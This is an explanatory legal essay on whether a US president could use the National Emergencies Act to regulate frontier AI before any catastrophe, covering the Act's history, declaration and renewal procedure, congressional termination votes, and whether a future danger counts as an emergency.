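# Can the US National Emergencies Act Support Regulation of a Technology Before It Causes an Emergency?

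## The National Emergencies Act and the question of future dangers

The National Emergencies Act (NEA), a 1976 US statute, governs how presidents declare, renew and end national emergencies. Declaring one lets a president use powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies in other statutes. Presidents declared national emergencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and after Hurricane Katrina, and they have declared them often in recent years. Elizabeth Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), counted nine in the first eight months of President Trump's second term.

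Since 2023, a few writers have asked whether a president could use the Act to regulate artificial intelligence, particularly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. The catastrophe these writers worry about has not happened, so a president would have to declare an emergency in anticipation of it, and it is not obvious that the law allows that.

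### Why Congress passed the Act

In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland proposed a study of what would happen if the country ended the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. That declaration was still in force, and the government was relying on it to fight in Vietnam. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), which Mathias chaired jointly with Frank Church of Idaho, found four emergencies still in force, although senators had thought Truman's was the only one. The other three were Franklin Roosevelt's in 1933 over the banking crisis and Richard Nixon's in 1970 over a postal strike and in 1971 over currency and foreign trade.

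At that time, a declaration activated every emergency power in federal law, whatever its subject, so a declaration over a postal strike made available the same powers as one over the Korean War. These included seizing property, taking control of transport and communications, and restricting travel. Declarations did not expire automatically. According to the committee, most Americans then alive had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

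Nobody knew how many of these powers there were, though the investigators knew of at least 200 when they started. Finding the rest by hand would have meant reading all 86 volumes of the *Statutes at Large*, but the Air Force had the US Code on computer tape at a base in Colorado, and the committee's staff searched it for phrases such as "national emergency" and "invasion". The search returned several thousand passages. Two teams removed the trivial ones and checked the others against the original statutes, which left 470 provisions.

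The committee also disliked that old powers were being used for purposes far from their original ones. A Civil War law that let the cavalry buy horse feed while Congress was away was later used to fund marines in Lebanon and troops in Southeast Asia. In 1933, Congress passed broad economic measures after eight hours of debate across both houses, with a single copy of the bill on the floor. President Johnson used that year's banking law in 1968 to restrict American companies' investment abroad. This history is relevant to AI because one of the statutes people now propose to use dates from 1934.

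The House passed the bill by 388 votes to 5, and President Ford signed it on September 14, 1976. The powers activated under the four old emergencies lapsed two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) notes that the Act did not formally cancel the four proclamations, though they no longer activated any powers.

In 1976, Congress was thus dealing with emergencies that had long ended. An AI declaration would have the opposite problem, if it is one, because it would come before the emergency.

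### What a declaration switches on

The idea behind the Act predates it. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let Truman seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described a better way to prepare for a crisis, in which Congress grants extraordinary powers that "lie dormant in normal times" and the president can activate them by proclaiming an emergency. These are usually called standby powers. Jackson liked this arrangement because Congress sets the limits in advance, and anyone affected can read in the statute what the government may do to them. He was more wary of presidents who claimed emergency authority without a statute. He guessed that the framers of the Constitution had suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". The special committee used his opinion as its guide.

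The NEA regulates the use of standby powers and creates none. Section 201 of the U.S. Congress' *National Emergencies Act* (1976) authorizes the president to declare an emergency only "with respect to Acts of Congress" that grant special powers for such a period. The Senate Committee on Government Operations chose this narrow wording because it feared that a looser text from the House might be mistaken for a new grant of authority. Its report is in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 3884*, the White House file in which Ford's aide Jim Cannon (1976) recommended that the president sign the bill. The committee wrote that the Act "is not intended to enlarge or add to Executive power", so a president could exercise only the powers that other statutes delegate.

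A declaration under the Act activates powers in other statutes, and those statutes determine what the government can do. The Act itself contains no rules about banks, ships or software, and a declaration alone doesn't oblige any private company to do anything. Since 1976 the president has also had to name the statutes being used, which ended the earlier practice of activating all of them at once.

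The best-known inventory is *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Its June 2024 update lists 137 powers that may become available when the president declares an emergency, and 13 more that require Congress to declare one. Goitein, who directs the center's work on national security, still used the figure of 137 in October 2025. *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024), from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the president, gives the number as "over 130". Some of the 470 powers in the older list never needed a declaration, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The fall from 470 to 137 therefore does not show how much Congress has repealed.

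The 137 powers vary widely. One lets the Secretary of Transportation waive truck weight limits on Interstate 95 between Augusta and Bangor, Maine, for bulk deliveries of jet fuel to an Air National Guard base. Another lets the president suspend the rules on chemical and biological weapons, including the ban on testing them on human subjects. Others cover farmland, fuel, medical waste and an island in the Panama Canal. The Brennan Center could find no recorded use of many of the 137. A few are formidable. Goitein singles out the powers to shut down or take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. She adds that even these do not override constitutional rights.

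The Defense Production Act of 1950 is not on the list, although people often call it an emergency law. It gives the president broad powers over domestic industry in the interest of national defense, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency, as the Senate committee noted in 1976. President Biden relied on this act, not the NEA, in October 2023 when he required developers of large AI models to report their safety tests to the government.

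### Proposals to use the Act on AI

The most direct call for a declaration came in 2023, in The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*. That March, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other technologists had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. The essay argued that they should have written to the government, because companies chasing profit would not stop when asked. It cited Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 because he was worried about a German atomic bomb. The essay therefore considered it "reasonable to declare a national emergency now", if only so that the government could decide when a pause should begin.

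The essay cites a 5 percent probability from *The Economist* that AI will exterminate the human race, while conceding that many of the experts consulted saw no risk at all. It argues that airlines would ground whole fleets if crashes came anywhere near that rate. The comparison is loose, because a 5 percent crash rate would mean visible disasters every day, while nobody can observe the rate at which AI ends the world. Still, it seems right that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be worth a government's attention.

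*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Still, the modest version of the point holds: a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be worth a government's attention."*

As law, the essay is weaker. It wants the president to place government-paid, nonvoting directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors, with the right to read every internal document on AI development. It names no standby power that would permit this. Instead it appeals to the president's war powers and to an "inherent emergency power", and it tries to distinguish the steel seizure case on the ground that steel did not threaten the existence of the state. The declaration does almost no work in the argument. (The essay also misdates the Act to 1974.)

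The Center for American Progress made a more cautious proposal in *The White House*, a 2024 chapter written with Governing for Impact. It wanted the National Security Council to draft a memorandum describing how an AI system might suddenly endanger the country, for instance by crashing the stock market or helping someone build a biological weapon. The memorandum would set criteria for emergency action and match them to existing powers, and the administration would share the plan with Congress and the public where possible. The chapter does not propose declaring an emergency now. But it describes the president's powers as usable "in anticipation of" dangerous AI systems as well as in response to them, and gives no argument for this.

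The fullest legal survey is LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization. It asks whether the government could track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release, all without a new law. The short answer it gives is "no". Its long answer covers eleven groups of authorities, deliberately including some far-fetched ones, and only two of the powers it examines under the heading of emergencies matter here:

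- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president regulate transactions with a foreign interest. It was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies in LawAI's count.
- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over radio stations and certain electronic devices. LawAI thinks the definition of "device" could arguably take in data centers, but considers its use for AI unlikely.

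Congress could avoid this problem by passing a statute on AI, which would not require an emergency. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. An emergency declaration is appealing because a president can sign one without waiting for Congress to vote.

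### Three orders and three questions

Suppose a president finds that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next ten years at 5 percent. No such catastrophe has occurred. The figure is invented, and it should not be confused with the one in The New Republic, which concerned extinction and had no ten-year limit. The president declares a national emergency and signs three orders:

- Order A requires a federal license to train any AI model above a set size.
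- Order B bars foreign persons from using such models.
- Order C closes a list of named data centers.

The orders have the same purpose and rest on the same declaration, but they regulate different things. Order A governs what American companies do in the United States, whether or not a foreign party is involved. Order B governs dealings with foreigners, the traditional subject of IEEPA. Order C closes physical facilities, which is why section 606(c) is relevant. A court could uphold one order and strike down another.

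Anyone challenging them could raise three questions. The first is whether the president followed the procedure, including notifying Congress and naming the statutes invoked. The second is whether a 5 percent chance of a future disaster qualifies as a national emergency, a term the NEA does not define, and whether it meets any further test in the statute invoked, such as IEEPA's requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary threat." The third is whether that statute grants the power to license, bar or close.

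Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A president could follow every procedure for declaring an AI emergency, over a danger that everyone agreed was real, and cite only the provision on Interstate 95. The declaration could then at most allow heavier fuel trucks in Maine, not the regulation of AI.

On the second question, the Act's history weighs most heavily against declaring an emergency before one occurs. The Senate committee wrote in 1976 that the bill would make extraordinary powers available "only when emergencies actually exist". A challenger would quote that line early. The president's lawyers would answer that it comes from a committee report and that Congress put no such words in the statute.

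## How an emergency is declared, renewed and ended

The statute Congress wrote is mostly a short procedure. The current text, *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, renumbers the original Act's sections, so the old section 201 is now section 1621.

### Signing the declaration

To declare an emergency under section 1621, the president need only issue a proclamation, send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Act does not require the president to present evidence, meet a standard of proof or invite public comment, and it sets no time limit shorter than the yearly renewal. In the AI example, the president could leave the 5 percent estimate out of the proclamation.

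Section 1631 requires the president to name a statute before using any of its emergency powers. Two proclamations reprinted under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President* show how much the number of provisions named can vary. President Bush's proclamation, issued three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, named nine sections of military and Coast Guard law. President Trump's March 2020 proclamation on COVID-19 relied on one section of the Social Security Act, which allows the health secretary to waive some Medicare and Medicaid rules.

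The president can name further statutes later, in executive orders that also go to Congress and the Federal Register. A president could therefore declare an AI emergency using one modest power and add stronger ones months later. The president can also expand what the emergency covers. In January 2025 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, and twelve days later he extended it to drug trafficking from Canada. That extension became the basis for tariffs on Canadian goods.

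Section 1641 requires the president and the agencies to keep an index of their emergency orders and rules and to send them to Congress, confidentially where appropriate. The president must also report what the government spent on the emergency in each six-month period, within 90 days of the period's end. These reports leave out private costs. Order A, which licenses AI training, would cost developers far more than it would cost the government, but the report might show little beyond the salaries of the licensing staff.

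IEEPA, the likely basis for Order B, asks for more. Section 1703 of the U.S. Code tells the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to send it a report immediately after using the power. The report must cover five points:

- the circumstances that make the action necessary;
- why the president believes they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, with its source wholly or substantially abroad;
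- the powers the president will use and the actions planned;
- why those actions are necessary;
- which foreign countries they affect, and why.

Section 1703 would require the president to give reasons for Order B, although it sets no standard that the reasons must meet. A follow-up report would be due at least every six months. Because Order B bars all foreign persons from using large models, the president would have to explain why it applies to Britain as well as China, which could be awkward.

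### Which statutes need a declaration

Some emergency statutes apply in a "national emergency declared by the President". Others apply "in time of national emergency" and do not specify who decides whether there is one. In 1982 the Justice Department argued in a footnote that the NEA did not govern the second group. Under that reading, a president could use those statutes without declaring an emergency, naming the statutes being used or renewing the declaration.

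The department dropped that view in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016). The office advises the president on the law, and the rest of the executive branch normally follows its opinions, though courts need not. The 2016 opinion concluded that the NEA covers statutes with either kind of wording unless Congress has exempted them. Its best argument is that the narrower reading would make section 1621 almost redundant, because a statute that already requires a presidential declaration does not need a second law to require one.

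The 1982 footnote relied on testimony by future Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who ran the same office in 1975. Scalia told Congress that "this title" would not affect laws like the Defense Production Act, which presidents can use without declaring an emergency. The 2016 opinion points out that he meant only title I, the part of the bill that ended the four old emergencies. The correction leaves the Defense Production Act's main powers outside the NEA, but it stops a president from avoiding the NEA's procedure by choosing a statute with looser wording.

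The exemptions are of little use for AI because the five provisions listed in section 1651 all concern government contracts and claims. The opinion also left open whether the NEA applies to statutes with triggers other than a national emergency. That matters for Order C, the closing of data centers, because a president can activate section 606(c) of the Communications Act by proclaiming either a "threat of war" or a national emergency.

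### The declaration and the rules made under it

Companies would mostly have to obey rules written by a department. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final one. Courts can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or that goes beyond the agency's powers. But the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the act, so nobody can use it to challenge the proclamation itself or to object that the president took no comments before signing.

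A president can declare an emergency and leave the detailed regulations to an agency. President Reagan's order of May 1, 1985 declared an emergency, banned trade with Nicaragua and delegated his IEEPA powers to the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department issued the regulations. Anyone who willfully violates such regulations can now be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

Agencies can often skip the comment stage. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a "foreign affairs function", which would probably cover Order B. It also lets an agency skip comments for "good cause", for instance when delay would harm the public. Order A would be harder to exempt. Licensing American companies to train models in the United States is not obviously a foreign affairs function, and an agency claiming good cause would have to explain why a rule about a danger spread over ten years could not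 wait two months for comments. The president does not have to give such an explanation when declaring an emergency, so the fact that the catastrophe lies in the future may be a bigger obstacle at the comment stage than at the declaration.

Even without a comment period, a developer could sue over the rule, for example by arguing that the size at which a model needs a license is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

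### Renewal

An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To renew it under section 1622(d), the president must publish a notice and send it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. The notice need not contain new evidence, and Reagan's first renewal of the Nicaraguan emergency was four sentences long.

Presidents routinely renew emergencies. By September 2024, they had extended the emergency declared in September 2001 by a year 23 times. The Congressional Research Service counted 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, of which 39 were still in effect. Many had lasted nearly a decade, and the one President Carter declared over the hostages in Iran in 1979 was in its fifth decade. An AI emergency meant to cover a ten-year forecast would need nine renewals, which would not be unusual.

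Rules based on an emergency are most vulnerable when the presidency changes hands, because a president can also end an emergency by proclamation at any time. President Trump renewed his first emergency at the southern border on January 15, 2021, and President Biden ended it five days later, on his first day in office. On the day Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked Biden's proclamation and declared a new border emergency. AI developers plan data centers years ahead, but those rules could end on any inauguration day. Companies would still face penalties they had already incurred, and pending cases would continue.

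### How Congress lost its veto

Under the Act as passed in 1976, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required a majority in each house and did not go to the president.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, meant that Congress could no longer end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The House of Representatives, acting alone, had overruled the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through the process the Constitution prescribes for laws: both houses pass a measure, and the president signs it or two-thirds of each house override the veto. Congress amended the NEA in 1985, and the U.S. Code now requires a joint resolution "enacted into law" to end an emergency.

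Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped to lead the committee behind the original Act, sponsored the change. He thought it would make little difference in practice, because if Congress and the president disagreed, "we are at the same point of impasse" under either kind of resolution. That seems wrong, because under the 1976 text a majority in both houses could end an emergency whatever the president wanted. Since 1985, a president has been able to continue an emergency with the support of only 34 senators.

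A vote in 2026 showed the limits of a resolution passed without the president's signature. The NEA's procedure for such votes copies that of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, under which Congress can still vote to withdraw troops without the president's signature. Congress passed such a measure in June over the war with Iran, but McDaniel (2026), in *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, reported that it did not have the force of law.

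Congress still has a fast track for voting to end an emergency. Section 1622(c) gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending the emergency, and the full house three more days to vote on it. The other house then has the same deadlines. Any senator can force a vote in the Senate, and a simple majority there is enough, as CBS News reported of an emergency over Brazil. However, each house can change the deadlines that apply to it, because they count only as its own rules.

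### The votes

By early 2025, according to the U.S. Congress's research service, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies and exactly one had become law. The main votes since 2019 are these:

| Emergency | Votes to end it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Southern border, February and March 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Veto; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Southern border, September 2019 | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | Veto; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
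| COVID-19, March 2022 | Senate 48–47 | House did not act |
| COVID-19, November 2022 | Senate 62–36 | House did not act |
| COVID-19, February and March 2023 | House 229–197, Senate 68–23 | Biden signed it on April 10, 2023 |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | Senate 51–48 | Did not become law |
| Global tariffs, April 2025 | Senate 49–49 | Failed on the tie |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 52–48 | Did not become law |
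| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 50–46 | Did not become law |
| Global tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 51–47 | Did not become law |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | House 219–211 | Did not become law |

Congress is unlikely to get a better chance to end an emergency over a president's veto than it had in 2019. Trump had declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress refused him the money, so members were defending their own control of spending. Both houses twice passed a resolution to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed it each time. An override needs two-thirds of those voting in each house. The House fell 38 votes short in March, and the Senate fell seven short in October.

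The COVID-19 resolution succeeded because President Biden signed it. His administration had already announced that it would let the emergency end that May, so the resolution ended it a month earlier than planned.

Before 2025, hardly anyone in Congress wanted to end an emergency under IEEPA. In July 2023 the House voted on whether to end five of them, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and no resolution got more than 30 votes. These emergencies supported sanctions on foreigners, which are popular. Tariffs cost American importers money, and votes on ending the emergencies behind them were close. Votes on an AI emergency might be close too, because Order B would cut American developers off from their foreign customers, and the developers would presumably complain to their senators.

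Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025) reported the closest Senate result in the tariff fights, a tie that defeated the resolution. In the House, the majority prevented a vote. In March 2025, House Republicans adopted a rule under which the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days for resolutions against the tariff emergencies, so the committee's 15 days could never run out. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the tariffs, called this use of the calendar unprecedented. Democrats had also avoided a vote on the COVID-19 emergency in 2021, by switching off the fast track.

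The ban on tariff votes lapsed in February 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension, and six voted for the resolution itself the next day. The article put the chance of overriding a veto "between zero and nil", and noted that some Republicans who disliked the tariffs had voted against the resolution because a veto was certain. The IEEPA tariffs eventually ended because of a Supreme Court ruling rather than a vote in Congress.

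Trump then imposed new tariffs on Canada under a law almost a century old. Everett (2026) explained in *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* that individual senators could force a vote under the emergency laws but not under this one. A president who regulated AI under an ordinary statute would also avoid such votes, whereas an emergency declaration at least lets opponents put every senator on record.

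### When someone misses a step

Section 1622(b) requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency within six months of its declaration and every six months after that. Congress has almost never done so. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two such reviews in 1980, both over Iran, under its chairman Frank Church, who had co-led the committee behind the Act. Congress's researchers found no public record of another review before 2005.

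In *Beacon Products v. Reagan*, merchants who wanted to trade with Nicaragua argued that the emergency had ended automatically when Congress failed to meet to consider ending it. Breyer (1987), then a federal appeals judge in Boston and later a Supreme Court justice, rejected the argument for three reasons. First, Congress had provided in a neighboring subsection that an emergency ends automatically if the president fails to renew it, but had not done the same for its own failure to meet. Second, Congress had removed from a 1974 draft a clause that would have ended emergencies after six months unless Congress extended them. Third, if nobody in Congress bothers to hold a vote, the emergency is probably popular, and it would be odd for popular emergencies to end most easily.

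The merchants also argued that *Chadha* had made the whole Act void. Breyer did not decide this, because by then Reagan had renewed the emergency under the amended Act, and the court treated his notice as a new declaration. A challenger to an AI emergency might argue from this that an emergency has to exist on each anniversary, even if forecasts of disaster have become milder since the first declaration.

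*Beacon Products* concerned a mistake by Congress, and mistakes by the president may be more serious. A president who fails to declare an emergency or name a statute cannot use the power, and an emergency ends if the president fails to renew it. The effect of a late report is less clear, because the Act sets no penalty for one. A challenger could argue that every step is a condition of using emergency powers, because section 1621(b) makes them effective "only in accordance with this chapter". Breyer did not discuss that clause, but his reasoning suggests that courts would hesitate to cancel an emergency over paperwork when Congress has not told them to.

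### Order B from signature to first renewal

Suppose the president signs Order B on March 1, 2027, in a single document that declares the emergency and invokes IEEPA, as Reagan's did. The dates then fall as follows:

| Date | Step | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The president consults Congress, if possible | 1703(a) |
| March 1, 2027 | The president signs the order, sends it to Congress and the Federal Register, and reports on the five points | 1621, 1631, 1703(b) |
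| March 7 | The ban takes effect, if the president allows six days as Reagan did | Set by the order |
| April 7 | Both houses have voted on ending the emergency, if a member introduces a resolution on March 2 and nobody changes the deadlines | 1622(c) |
| September 1 | Congress should have met to consider a vote; the first follow-up report is due | 1622(b), 1703(c) |
| November 30 | The first expense report is due | 1641(c) |
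| December 2 | The president may now give notice of renewal | 1622(d) |
| March 1, 2028 | The emergency ends unless the president has given notice | 1622(d) |

The ban would thus be in force for a month before Congress could finish voting on it, even if both houses hurried. After a veto and a failed override, opponents in the Senate would probably have to wait until September to force another vote, because the Senate's handling of the COVID-19 resolutions suggests it allows only one forced vote on an emergency in each six-month period.

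Meanwhile, the Commerce or Treasury Department could issue detailed rules any time after March 1, perhaps without taking public comments. By the first renewal, American developers might have spent most of a year checking who their users are. No step in the table requires anyone outside the executive branch to agree that the danger is real.

### Bills to make emergencies lapse

Under many reform proposals, an emergency would lapse after a short period unless both houses voted to approve it. A president would then need a majority in each house to continue an emergency, instead of just over a third of one house to sustain a veto. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because the emergency would end under a law that a president had already signed, without any later vote. The idea resembles the clause that Congress dropped from the draft in 1974.

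Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the best-known version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, in 2019. Under his bill, a new emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and each yearly renewal would also need a vote. Members of both parties have backed similar bills, but Congress has not enacted one.

A narrower bill, described in *Murkowski Seeks to Reassert Congressional Power Over Foreign Trade and Tariffs* (Senator Murkowski's office, October 2025), would limit the president's ability to impose tariffs without congressional approval. It would not affect any of the three AI orders, since none of them imposes a tariff.

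Lee's bill exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, which are most of them. The practical reason is that dozens of sanctions programs depend on IEEPA, and Congress itself has often told presidents to use it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Without the exemption, members would have to vote every year to keep programs such as those on Congo, Libya and Yemen, or let them lapse.

The exemption would make a large difference to the AI orders. Orders A and C would need another statute and would end after 30 days if Congress did not act. Order B could continue under the present rules, and a president who expected opposition in Congress would be wise to declare a separate emergency for it.

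## Whether a danger that has not arrived counts as a national emergency

A president can complete the Act's procedure without showing that an emergency exists. But section 1621 allows the president to declare only a "national emergency", and that term must have limits. If it excludes harms that have not happened yet, all three AI orders fail, whatever the other statutes they rely on allow.

### The definition Congress removed

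The Act has never contained a general definition of "national emergency." The closest provision is section 101(b), which counts an emergency as "in effect" if the president has made a general declaration of one. Congress wrote that provision only to identify the old emergencies it was ending in 1976. It would also make a poor general test, because anything a president declared an emergency would qualify.

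The House had passed a bill that came closer to setting a standard. It would have let a president proclaim an emergency after finding that doing so was required to defend the Constitution or for the country's "common defense, safety, or well-being." The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal law center, quotes the bill in *The National Emergencies Act Is Not a Blank Check*, published shortly before the 2019 border declaration.

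House members disagreed about the effect of this wording. In the debate, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Emergency Powers Act* (1975), one member explaining the bill said the wording gave the president no new authority and only indicated the "general nature" of the circumstances in which a president could declare an emergency. John Anderson of Illinois said it defined when a president may do so. A declaration about AI would easily have met the standard, since a president who believed AI had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could call a proclamation essential to public safety.

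The Senate Committee on Government Operations removed the wording in August 1976, after consulting several experts on constitutional law. In its report, the committee called the House text "overly broad". It decided that the statutes granting the powers should determine when a president may declare an emergency, and wrote that its own amendment "makes no attempt to define" a proper declaration.

Those statutes seldom define "national emergency" either. The Constitutional Accountability Center discusses two that apply when a president declares an emergency under the NEA that requires, or in one case may require, the use of the armed forces. This condition limits which emergencies qualify but doesn't define an emergency. Readers who follow the committee's advice to look in other statutes will often find only a reference back to the Act.

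Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, the likely basis for Order C, is more helpful. It applies when the president proclaims "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". The word "other" implies that public peril is itself a kind of national emergency, and a peril can exist before it does any damage.

Congress's deletion of the standard doesn't really support either side in a dispute over an AI declaration. The committee was worried about creating new presidential authority, and it did not say whether the harm must already have happened. Opponents of a declaration could argue that Congress rejected a standard loose enough to cover future dangers, but the president's lawyers could reply that Congress put no other standard in its place.

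### The case against declaring early

The argument that a president cannot declare an AI emergency in advance has three premises:

1. "Emergency" ordinarily means something sudden and pressing.
2. Congress passed the NEA to stop presidents from using crisis powers when there was no crisis.
3. A danger that is years away leaves Congress time to pass a law.

Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and writers on the left and right agree on the ordinary meaning of "emergency". *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, uses the same dictionary definition as the Constitutional Accountability Center: "an unforeseen combination of circumstances or the resulting state that calls for immediate action". Goitein also describes emergencies as sudden and unexpected. Canaparo and Larkin conclude that a president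 cannot treat as an emergency something "seen far over the horizon", such as the end of the government's fiscal year.

The requirement of surprise is too strict if taken literally. Forecasters see hurricanes coming days ahead, and President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, two days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore. The Constitutional Accountability Center also quotes a second dictionary meaning of "emergency", "an urgent need for assistance or relief", which does not mention surprise.

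A danger that is not urgent is harder to call an emergency. Robert Drinan, a Massachusetts congressman who wanted a stricter bill, told the House in 1975 that an emergency was by definition short-term and "something urgent". But the harm can come later as long as the need to act is urgent. A gas leak is an emergency before anything explodes, even if most leaks never explode, because someone has to turn off the gas now. A house near an earthquake fault is also in danger, but this is not an emergency, because its owner can strengthen the walls next year. A president declaring an AI emergency would need to show that the danger, like the gas leak, requires immediate action.

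The best evidence that the Act requires an existing emergency is the Senate committee's statement that these powers should be used "only when emergencies actually exist." Edward Hutchinson, the senior Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, likewise said that the bill would confine the powers to actual periods of emergency. The Constitutional Accountability Center points out that the Act lets a president "declare" an emergency, and argues that to declare something means to make known what already exists. In other laws, Congress has let presidents act whenever they determine that the national interest requires it, but it did not use that wording in this Act.

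The reply is that Congress was dealing with states of emergency that had continued after their crises ended, so it required expiry dates, reports and votes. These work equally well on a declaration made early. The argument about the word "declare" doesn't exclude future harms either, because a dangerous situation can exist now even if the damage comes later.

Congress also considered a proposal by Drinan to end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress extended it or could not meet because of an armed attack. The House instead accepted an amendment by Spark Matsunaga of Hawaii that created the Act's yearly renewal, which a president can repeat any number of times. This history makes it hard to argue that every emergency under the Act must be brief.

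Still, the history should worry anyone who favors declaring an emergency early. The crisis behind an old emergency ends at some point, and people can then argue that the emergency should end too, but a feared catastrophe that never happens has no end date. Each year without the catastrophe could mean that the rules are working or that the danger was never real, and a president who wanted to renew the emergency would choose the first explanation.

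**Time to legislate.** Goitein sees emergency powers as a temporary measure until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. Canaparo and Larkin think Congress usually has time. It is in session 11 months of the year, and it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. They say it took 14 days to authorize force after September 11, but both houses voted within three days, which strengthens their case.

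They also have a good historical example of how Congress can prepare. In 1792 it allowed the president to call out the militia against an insurrection, but only after a judge certified that local law enforcement could not cope. The law expired after two years. George Washington used it in 1794 against the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising over a tax. Congress had planned for an insurrection in advance, and the president acted once one occurred. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers had a similar division of labor in mind in 1976, when it urged Congress to "anticipate diverse scenarios" and prepare for them.

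However, Congress moved fast in 1941 and 2001 because the attacks had already happened. Acting quickly afterward would be little use if the catastrophe can't be reversed. Prevention can also take a long time to set up. In an essay that LawAI (2026) announced, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee "transformative AI" (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did), so society cannot wait until such systems exist. They also want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building institutions and legal authorities. Only Congress can create new legal authority, so their argument supports an early statute at least as well as an early declaration.

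Suppose, for illustration, that Congress would need two years to pass a licensing law and an agency would need another two to set up the licensing office. If the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, 2 percentage points of it fall in those four years. Order A would skip the two years in Congress, so licensing would start two years sooner. Even if licensing worked perfectly, that would prevent at most one percentage point more of the risk than an immediate effort to legislate. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is still a lot, but if all the risk fell in the last three years of the decade, the declaration would gain nothing.

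The president might answer that Congress will not pass a law in two years, or ever. This answer has some support in an older idea of emergency power, which the Congressional Research Service traces to John Locke. Locke thought that the executive might need broad discretion where existing law provided no remedy, but he was partly concerned with legislatures that were not sitting. If Congress is sitting and declines to regulate AI, it has arguably made a decision, and the president's disagreement with that decision is not an emergency.

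This third premise seems the strongest, although the Act's text does not make a declaration depend on whether Congress has time to act. It also gets stronger as the years pass. A president could plausibly describe the first year of an AI emergency as a stopgap until Congress legislates, but that would be very hard to believe by the ninth renewal.

### Where Congress wrote future danger into the law

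In other emergency statutes Congress has mentioned future harm expressly. Here are four of them:

| Statute | Wording | What the government may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, 2005 | a "credible risk" that a disease or other threat "may in the future constitute such an emergency" | Protect makers of vaccines and drugs from lawsuits |
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 564 | "a domestic emergency, or a significant potential for a domestic emergency" | Allow the use of unapproved drugs and tests |
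| Federal Power Act, section 215A | "the occurrence or imminent danger of" certain attacks or solar storms that disrupt the power grid | Order power companies to protect the grid |
| Stafford Act | federal help that states need "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe" | Send aid |

A challenger would argue that Congress says so when it wants to cover future dangers, so the NEA leaves them out by not mentioning them. This common type of argument is strongest when the provisions being compared are in the same statute or Congress passed them together. Three of these four provisions date from after 2000, so they are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1976.

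The age of the statutes does not defeat the argument, though, because by 1976 Congress had already passed laws that explicitly mentioned threats. The disaster relief law of 1974, which the Stafford Act replaced, covered help to avert the threat of a disaster. The Senate Special Committee's list of emergency laws included one that let a president stop publishing regulations after finding the nation "threatened by attack".

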